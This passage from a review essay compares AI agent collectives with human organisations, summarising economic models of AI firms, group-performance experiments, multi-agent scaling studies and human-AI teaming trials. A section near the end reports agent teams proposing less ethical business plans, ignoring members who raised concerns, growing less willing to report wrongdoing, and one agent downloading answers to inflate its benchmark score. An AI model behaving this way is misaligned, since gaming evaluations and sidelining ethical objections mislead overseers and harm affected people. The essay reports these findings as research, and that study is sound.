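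The most extreme result is that once AI's coordination score passes 1, output per copy grows without limit as the firm gets larger, and in a very large market a single AI firm makes nearly all the sales. This result depends on the score staying the same whether the firm has ten members or ten million. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent such a firm from taking over.

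The same formula applies to people and AI, so human firms could also grow without limit if people scored above 1. Imas and colleagues assume that limited attention and private interests keep people below this threshold, while AI might cross it. They leave open whether it will, and in the experiments they cite, current groups of agents score below it.

### A model that assumes AI is easier to coordinate

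Banerjee and Singh (2026) ask in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* when a company should replace an employee with AI. Their rule is to choose whichever costs less after adding a penalty for risks such as mistakes, lawsuits and bad publicity. If a person costs 100 plus 5 for risk, and an AI costs 60 plus 50 for risk, the company should keep the person, because 105 is less than 110.

In this model, either people or AI do the whole of a task, depending on which is cheaper. Splitting the task equally would cost 107.5, halfway between the two totals, so sharing never saves money. An AI-only company is best if AI is cheaper at every task, and a mixed company is best if people are cheaper at some tasks and AI at others. People and AI share a single task only if their costs are equal or something forces them to, such as a law requiring a human to do part of the work.

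Imas and colleagues predict mixed firms under a wider range of conditions because, in their formula, a team does better when it balances its weaknesses. Banerjee and Singh add up the costs of separate workers, so no worker in their model makes another more productive, but they acknowledge that other cost formulas could lead to gradual replacement.

Their treatment of management assumes more of the conclusion. A manager's cost rises with each level of the hierarchy, and they assume it rises no faster for AI than for people. Suppose a company has three layers of managers, and costs rise by 30% a level for people and 15% for AI. A human head of the company then costs 1.3³, or about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary worker, and an AI head costs 1.15³, or about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary AI worker. If AI and human workers cost the same, the AI head costs about 31% less than the human one.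 If the two percentages were swapped, the human head would cost about 31% less.

Banerjee and Singh justify this assumption partly by saying that AI agents don't distort information strategically. That is close to assuming that the agents share the organisation's goals, which Hadfield and Koh doubt. Banerjee and Singh agree that whether their assumption holds in a particular organisation is an empirical question.

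The result that AI makes hierarchies flatter also depends on the assumption that, once AI is available, removing a layer from a hierarchy deeper than a certain level never raises costs. Given this assumption, it is unsurprising that the best hierarchy is no deeper than before.

### Decisions that managers keep

In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), people stay in charge and AI helps them manage. Each subordinate takes up a share of a manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of this, but some decisions may still need a person, such as an editor's decision to publish a contested story. The share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes is:

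time per subordinate = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Without AI, supervising each subordinate takes a share *c₀* of a manager's time. *K* is the amount of AI, γ is how effectively it saves time, and *f* is the part of that share that AI can't remove. As *K* grows, the share per subordinate falls towards *f*, so a manager can never supervise more than 1/*f* people.

In Farach's numerical example, *c₀* is 0.3, so a manager without AI can supervise about three people. If *f* is 0.06, no amount of AI raises this above 16 or 17. By his formula, a firm of 10,000 workers would have about 4,300 managers without AI and at least about 640 with it. If *f* is zero, the number of managers keeps falling towards zero as AI increases.

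Farach assumed these values rather than measuring them. Whether the remaining decisions limit team size depends on whether they increase with the number of subordinates. A decision that serves a whole project takes the same time however many people work on the project, so it doesn't by itself limit the size of the team. Farach also leaves out decisions that a firm can test cheaply by trying the alternatives. An organisation with many AI copies could try more alternatives at once, which might reduce the number of decisions that need a person.

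An AI-only firm would escape the limit on human managers if AI could make the remaining decisions well. Farach cites Pan and colleagues, who tested AI models on choices from software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. The test had no human scores, so it doesn't show that people would do better.

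### Cheaper coordination between firms

Coase's argument also allows that AI could make firms smaller instead of producing a giant AI firm. If AI makes it easier to find suppliers, agree on terms and check the results, firms may buy more from one another and do less themselves. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict this for fields where knowledge changes quickly, though they also founded a company that builds software for this kind of business.

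Klein and Wieczorek compare two ways of connecting suppliers. If each of 1,000 suppliers needs a separate connection to every other, they must maintain 499,500 connections. If they all use one standard way of exchanging requests and results, 1,000 connections are enough. Somebody still has to check that the suppliers' work fits together. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that their form of organisation is stable only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers working on it.

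AI lowers the cost of coordination inside firms as well as between them, so the size of firms will depend on which cost falls faster. A market of small AI firms might produce as much as one giant firm, but because its members would have competing interests, it would be less able to pursue a single goal against a government that tried to stop it.

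## Experiments on groups of people and groups of AI agents

Whether groups of AI agents can surpass human organisations depends partly on how much a group gains from each extra member. Psychologists have measured this for people since at least the 1920s, and computer scientists have recently begun to measure it for AI agents.

Whether a group does better than individuals depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle in an hour. If four people try it separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A group of four that solves the puzzle half the time does much better than one person, but worse than four people working separately. Similarly, a team of ten AI agents may do better than one agent simply because it used ten times as much computing.

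### When people do better together

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises several early experiments. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. Members also caught one another's mistakes. On the puzzles nobody solved, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. But in 1955, Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out that much of the advantage in studies like this could come from the arithmetic above, because a group of four is more likely than one person to include somebody who can solve the puzzle alone.

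Bigger groups don't always do better. In a 1952 experiment using the game of twenty questions, pairs and groups of four both outperformed individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. Experience of working together can matter more than size. AI Impacts describes a 2015 study of lie detection in which groups with a shared history outperformed groups of strangers, who had done no better than individuals in earlier research. Most laboratory groups are strangers who meet for an hour or two, so these experiments may understate what an established organisation can do.

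Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2021. They asked 1,200 people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and rules limited who could live near whom. Adding students, rooms and rules made the problem more complex without changing its basic type. After everyone had completed a first round alone, the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three.

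On simple problems, the groups were less efficient than the best of the people working alone. On complex ones, they finished about as quickly as the fastest individual and earned more points per minute than the most efficient one. The groups tried more solutions, and a wider range of them, but the very best individuals still found better ones. Working together on complex problems improved speed and efficiency more than it raised the highest score, and some experiments on AI agents have found a similar pattern.

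### A general ability of groups

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. A single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the differences between groups in the first of their two studies. It also predicted how well groups played checkers against a computer.

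Surprisingly, this factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, whether measured by the group's average score or its highest. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when no one dominated the conversation.

Critics challenged both parts of this result in 2017. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three similar studies and found that individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied with an analysis of 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people. They found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

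The dispute matters for AI because developers mostly improve models one at a time. If a group's ability comes mainly from its members, better models should produce better teams with little extra effort. If it comes mainly from how the members work together, developers will also have to teach models to cooperate.

### Kasparov against the World

The largest of these contests was a single chess game. In June 1999, Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to play against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Four young players, including the American Irina Krush, recommended moves. Volunteers posted detailed analysis on a public forum, and some checked it with chess programs.

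Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and he called it the greatest game in the history of chess. The crowd almost certainly played better than nearly all of its members could have played alone, but it still lost to one exceptional person. It also had problems that a company might avoid. Kasparov later acknowledged reading the crowd's public forum. Near the end, a recommendation from Krush reached the website too late for the vote, and the crowd chose a worse move.

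One game can't show how much strength the crowd added, and a team of 50 grandmasters with a private forum might have beaten Kasparov. But voters could only choose among moves that somebody had already found.

### Teams of agents with a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and software combined their results at the end. In centralised teams, one agent coordinated the others and checked their work. In decentralised teams, agents talked directly to one another, and hybrid teams combined this with a coordinator. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, always with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

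The best result came from financial analysis, where centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. Agents could study sales, costs and market data at the same time, then combine the results. The worst result came from planning in the game Minecraft, where every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Each object a player makes uses up materials, so each step changes which steps are possible next. On web browsing, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher than a single agent.

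Adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A team then had less room to improve on the single agent's score, but still had to use part of its budget for coordination. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which type of team would do best, and was right in 87% of new cases.

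Mistakes also spread through teams. By the researchers' measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose coordinators caught some of them. Teams also completed fewer tasks for the same number of tokens. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, which covers an earlier version of the study with 180 experiments, reports that single agents completed about three times as many as centralised teams and nearly five times as many as hybrid ones.

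Researchers at Stanford reached a similar conclusion using four models, five kinds of team and two tests of multi-step reasoning. A single agent was almost always the best option, or tied for best, when it had the same amount of computing as the teams, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*. When agents hand over work, they may leave out information that a single agent would have kept.

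An equal computing budget is a fair test of efficiency, but it gives each member of a large team very little to work with. Companies that run teams of agents often let them use more computing. One commercial research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

### A formula for agents and time

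Later experiments gave agents hours or days to work. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to eight agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive models. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU). A controlling program kept a shared pool of solutions and repeatedly gave an agent a promising one to improve, or two to combine. The score was the group's percentile on the contest's leaderboard, so a score of 70 means the group would have beaten about 70% of the entrants.

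After 24 hours, one agent reached 56.8 and eight agents reached 71.8. The researchers fitted a formula to the results for *N* agents working for *t* hours, here with logarithms to base 10:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The two logarithms mean that extra agents and extra hours both help less and less. They also multiply each other, so with a fixed amount of GPU time it is best to divide it between the two. With 24 GPU-hours to spend, the formula gives:

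| Agents | Hours each | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57 |
| 4 | 6 | 61 |
| 24 | 1 | 53 |

The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget. If the budget quadruples, the best plan is to run about twice as many agents for about twice as long.

Eight agents did much better than one only when they shared solutions. With a shared pool, they scored 76.0. When eight agents worked without seeing earlier solutions and the best result was kept, the score after 72 hours was 65.2, barely above the 63.5 of a single agent that could build on its own earlier work.

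The formula fits the data closely, but the data cover only one to eight agents. The researchers also chose a formula that always rises towards 100, so it can't show a point at which adding agents does harm. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them during training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that the benefit of more agents is specific to their design, in which agents explore separately and rarely wait for one another.

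### Many small teams

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups on 12 tasks that a computer could score, including writing fast code for graphics chips, formalising mathematics and designing structures. They compared three ways to use 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B: 100 separate agents, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Team members could post and read notes on a shared forum, but nobody was in charge. The researchers scored each arrangement by its best solution.

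Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks used for that comparison, by 8% to 30%. Increasing the single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four.

The explanation rests on the difference between a typical result and the best of several. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is:

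best score = μ + σ × a(N)

Here *a*(*N*) is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average (standard deviation 11.8), while a team of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). The expected best of 100 single agents is therefore 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 82, and the expected best of ten such teams is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or about 92.

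Separate agents benefit most from luck because they make many attempts, but their average score is low. A single large team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better. Its predictions were poor where scores were far from a bell curve, for example because many runs failed completely.

Cooperation itself also helped. On the same task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Both setups used ten agents for the same time, so the difference came from what the team members told one another. Doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours helped much less, raising its average from 52.0 to 52.7.

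At the same total cost, teams of the small model beat five agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks, so a team could sometimes replace a better model. But teams added little on tasks that were already easy for a model, and keeping the best of ten results requires a reliable way to identify it.

### Training agents to cooperate

Most early experiments used models that had learned to work alone. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. The company has since used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous mathematical problem.

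*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this kind of training. One model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all with the same weights. The chief executive decides which specialists to hire and what each should do, and the whole group shares files and a message board. During training, every member gets the same reward for the group's result, with no attempt to work out who contributed what. A time limit encourages them to work in parallel.

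The trained organisation outscored a single agent running the same model on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Its largest reported gain was on writing difficult mathematical proofs, where the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. It gained nothing on the coding tests. When the researchers put two other models into the same organisation without the training, each did worse than a single agent on 12 of 16 tests.

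Much of the improvement came from using more computing, since a single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the calculated running time.

Training also changed how the agents organised themselves. In software projects, the share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Nobody had told them to do either. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* also concludes that AI can learn to organise work, although the management scholar who wrote it had expected that people would have to design organisations for agents carefully.

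These results change how far the 2025 findings apply. Many earlier teams probably performed poorly in part because their models had never learned to cooperate. The 45% threshold may not hold for long tasks in which agents share discoveries, since the teams of ten raised an average score from 52.1 to 79.0. That score counts points on one task rather than the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't directly contradict the threshold. But the newer experiments support the older ones on efficiency, because a single agent with the same number of tokens usually comes close to the team.

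### How much time a team saves

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated what a team costs and how much time it saves. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore wrote half as many tokens as the lone agent. If they all work at the same speed as it does, they finish in half the time. Ord's estimate for 16 agents is about twice as many tokens again:

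| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Completion time is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents. If the pattern continued, 100 agents would finish in a tenth of the time one agent takes and use ten times as many tokens. More generally, Sunehag notes that a collective can outperform its members yet need more total work than a single system with their combined resources.

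The exact rate is uncertain. Ord also estimated that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. At that rate, using 100 agents would help as much as giving one agent about 9 to 25 times as many tokens.

Two other experiments give a rough check. The organisation of up to nine agents in Zarov and colleagues' study was about three times faster than one agent, which matches the square root of nine. But it used no more tokens than the lone agent, so the lost speed presumably came from agents waiting for one another rather than from extra work. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found that 15 agents used a fixed number of tokens 6.6 to 7.3 times faster than one agent did, a speedup well above the square root of 15, which is about 3.9. Larger groups started slowly, but on one task they ended with almost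 the same result as the smallest.

Economists have a similar estimate for human researchers, who can also hinder one another by working on the same ideas. According to Clark, Ord's figures put teams of agents in much the same position as teams of people. If so, AI's advantage in large groups comes more from how cheaply an operator can add members than from any special ability to cooperate.

A team's speed also differs from its ability to solve harder problems. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence suggests larger teams make logarithmic gains at best on such problems. Each tenfold increase in agents would then add at most as many points to a team's score as the previous one.

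### Crowding and managers

Some experiments have found that groups do best at a certain size. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had agents identify a national flag when each could see only part of it. The agents exchanged guesses until at least 85% agreed for three rounds in a row or they ran out of turns. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that, in the same research, teams that combined models with complementary strengths outperformed teams of a single model.

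The number 16 is unlikely to apply elsewhere, because a flag contains a limited amount of information. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, but they defined the optimum as the fewest tokens per agent. That measure excludes the quality of the result, and total token use kept rising as they added agents.

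Experiments have had mixed results on whether teams of AI agents do better with a manager. Centralised teams did best on the financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. But when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work to the other nine, these teams did worse than teams without a leader.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on long programming projects. When they used an existing system in which agents chose their own work, two agents built the same feature. The two overlapped again on the next feature, even though one of them had posted a note claiming it. In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an adviser assigned a different experiment to each worker. Progress slowed whenever they removed these assignments, and the adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens. The adviser started afresh each round from a summary of the measured results, so it didn't have to remember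 a long conversation. This may explain why it helped where other managers hindered the work.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team of AI agents can behave badly even when each agent behaves well on its own. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks asked for consulting advice on problems that real companies had tried to solve by allegedly illegal means. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits. The real company had paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

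On average, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers scored mainly against the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the consulting tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

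The researchers read the agents' messages to find out why. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered its ethics, but in a team, an agent responsible only for financial projections might never do so. When some agents raised concerns, others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts. These problems are familiar from human companies, but here every agent was a copy of the same model, so copying an agent's values does not guarantee that a group of copies will act on them.

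With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores between teams and single agents fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed the same in the news task. The teams' business advantage in the consulting tasks also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062, so much of the earlier advantage may have come from a greater willingness to propose harmful plans rather than from better teamwork. OpenAI's models showed little consistent difference between teams and single agents.

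The agents trained by Zarov and colleagues had a narrower problem. In two of three test scenarios, they became less likely to report wrongdoing to people outside the group as training continued. The training had never rewarded them for doing so, which may be the cause. They almost never took harmful actions themselves, and at least 99% of those acting as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report.

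Cheating can spread from one agent to another, as Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026, and it makes the performance of AI collectives harder to measure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agents on 20 research tasks, and the agents beat the best published result on 11. When the researchers checked the code by hand, they found problems with five of those 11 results. In one case, an agent had downloaded the correct answers and built a table to look them up.

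### Missing trials against human organisations

The studies of people mostly compare small groups with individuals, and the studies of AI agents compare teams with single agents or with other teams. None of these experiments compares an AI collective with a human organisation on the same long task.

The Kaggle results come closest. With a newer model, the eight agents in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' study reached the 83rd percentile of human entrants after three days. But the entrants were individuals and small teams, many working in their spare time, and they competed years earlier with older tools. Companies have also given agents long projects, but without a human team for comparison. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a large group of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of the polished browsers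 that human organisations have built with far more time and money.

A fair trial must measure costs as well as results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests plotting the scores of agents and people against what they spend, in the same units. In an invented example, an AI collective scores 60 for $1,000 but only 65 for $100,000, while a company scores 20 and 80 on the same budgets. The AI wins on the small budget and the company on the large one. METR usually draws curves of this shape, with agents improving quickly at first and then levelling off sooner than people do.

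Such a trial would be expensive, because the company would have to do the whole project without knowing what the AI had produced. The organisers would also have to decide whether the company's staff could use AI. Allowing it would test Benthall's objection directly, while banning it would mean comparing AI with an organisation using older technology.

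## Experiments on people working with AI and AI working alone

Benthall's objection holds only if people keep adding something to the AI they use. A trial can test whether they do by comparing how people alone, AI alone, and people with AI perform on the same task.

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 80% with AI. If the AI alone gets 75% right, the doctors have improved on it, but if it gets 90% right, they have lowered its accuracy by overruling or misunderstanding it. A trial that doesn't test the AI alone would show in both cases that AI helps doctors. That may be all a hospital needs to know if the law requires a doctor to decide, but the trial can't show whether the doctors add anything to the AI's accuracy.

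### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. The experiments produced 370 results, which the review expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

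On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. The experiments could therefore support using AI assistance or avoiding it, depending on which comparison is used.

When people had to choose among fixed options, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task probably wasn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that people can leave to AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then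 made the final choice.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI was better, adding people cost 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
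| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Simple arithmetic makes this harder as AI improves. In a yes-or-no task where a person can overrule the AI, the combined score is:

combined score = AI's score + mistakes corrected − right answers overruled

If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, there are only five mistakes to correct. Someone who overrules it in ten cases and is right in three of them lowers the score to 95 + 3 − 7 = 91. They would raise the score only if they were right in more than half of the cases where they overruled the AI.

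These results don't rule out better ways for people and AI to work together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. The review also left out tasks that either people or AI could not do alone, including some where combining them might help most.

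### Medicine

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors descriptions of difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Members of the public make even less use of a model's knowledge. In a trial first reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a medical situation described to them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and didn't always recognise a correct suggestion from the model.

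*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) used a formula to combine the answers of five language models with more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had already made for 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups outperformed groups of doctors and groups of models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. Neither doctors nor models overruled each other, so a doctor's error could not simply replace a model's correct answer.

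*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a similar result from Abels and Lenaerts, who in 2025 tested groups of 2 to 16 members. Groups that mixed people with language models did better than groups of only people or only models. This partly answers the question Kohli left open about mixed panels. But the models in Zöller's study were older than today's, so the doctors probably had more to add than they would now.

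### Software and professional work

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, so people's own impressions are not a reliable replacement for a trial.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, it reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers had declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain more than most from AI, so their absence makes AI look less useful. The raw figures were still more favourable to AI than those from the first trial. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though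 both results were consistent with AI having no effect.

Neither trial tested AI working alone. In a separate test in 2025, the closest to such a comparison, METR gave 18 of the original tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Developers were therefore still contributing something that the AI could not at that time. Later models are far more capable, but a trial in which a developer must take part can't show when developers stop adding anything to the AI's work.

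A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble has the same gap. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, report on 791 professionals who developed ideas for new products. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. In an earlier version of the paper, with 776 participants, the quality of the proposals compared with those of individuals without AI was:

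| Condition | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Pairs without AI | 0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | 0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person to work with the AI did almost nothing for average quality, though pairs with AI did produce more of the very best proposals. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, while both groups wrote more balanced proposals with it. So in this task, AI replaced much of what a colleague from another department normally provides. The experiment doesn't show what the AI would have proposed on its own.

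### Forecasting trials

Forecasting is a good subject for such trials because events eventually show which forecasts were right, and a model can't have learned the answer during training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when its instructions made it overconfident. But this isn't evidence that people make an AI's forecasts more accurate.

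Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot with all three conditions. Teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and each member then gave a separate forecast. Some teams could use one of four language models. Ming scored the forecasts by their squared error on a scale from 0 to 100, on which answering 50% to every question scores 25 and lower is better. She then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

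| Group | Forecasters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used AI to back up a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. The nine who reasoned with the AI beat the best single model, which scored 4.6. They tended to look for events that might make a forecast wrong, while the model supplied the data.

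Nine people are too few to establish much, and Ming didn't assign anyone to a way of working. The nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's point of view, so telling everyone to copy their method might not work. But even a small minority could be enough for an organisation that can identify them and let them do the forecasting.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no such benefit. They had people and AI models rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much each would raise. The rankings by 346 managers and three trained investors had correlations with the actual result of between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Given two projects, it picked the more successful one about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for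 the best human.

Combining human and AI forecasts didn't improve on that model. But Csaszar and colleagues averaged finished forecasts, so nobody could question the AI's reasoning. Everyone also saw the same information, whereas a real investor might call the founders.

### Chess with engines

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines. In 1997 Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program, or engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The engines caught both players' tactical errors, so Kasparov could no longer win by making fewer of them.

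In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Garry Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the engines to examine the right positions and deciding what to do when the engines disagreed. He thought this had outweighed the grandmasters' greater chess ability.

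This advantage didn't last. At a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42, although these totals also depend on how many of each took part. By 2017, an engine playing alone could win a freestyle tournament. Nobody can date the change exactly, because the entrants had different computers and different preparation. It came sooner in fast games, where a person has time only to accept the engine's move.

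In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. They can choose which engine to trust and leave it to study one position overnight. Yet players have drawn the great majority of games in recent world championship finals. Most experts think that chess is a draw with best play, and a good engine with enough time rarely makes a losing mistake.

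A player may find a better plan than the engine's first choice and still only draw, because the opponent's engine defends well enough. The large number of draws therefore can't show that the players contribute nothing. Once AI gets close to the best possible play, human help may be real but make no difference to the result.

### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

A ceiling on performance could also mean that AI has little room to pull ahead of people, if they are already close to it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that few real tasks are like chess, where the limits of the human mind are severe enough for machines to far outperform people. In many other tasks, results depend heavily on chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that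 trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

They predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI will not outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes both predictions in full.

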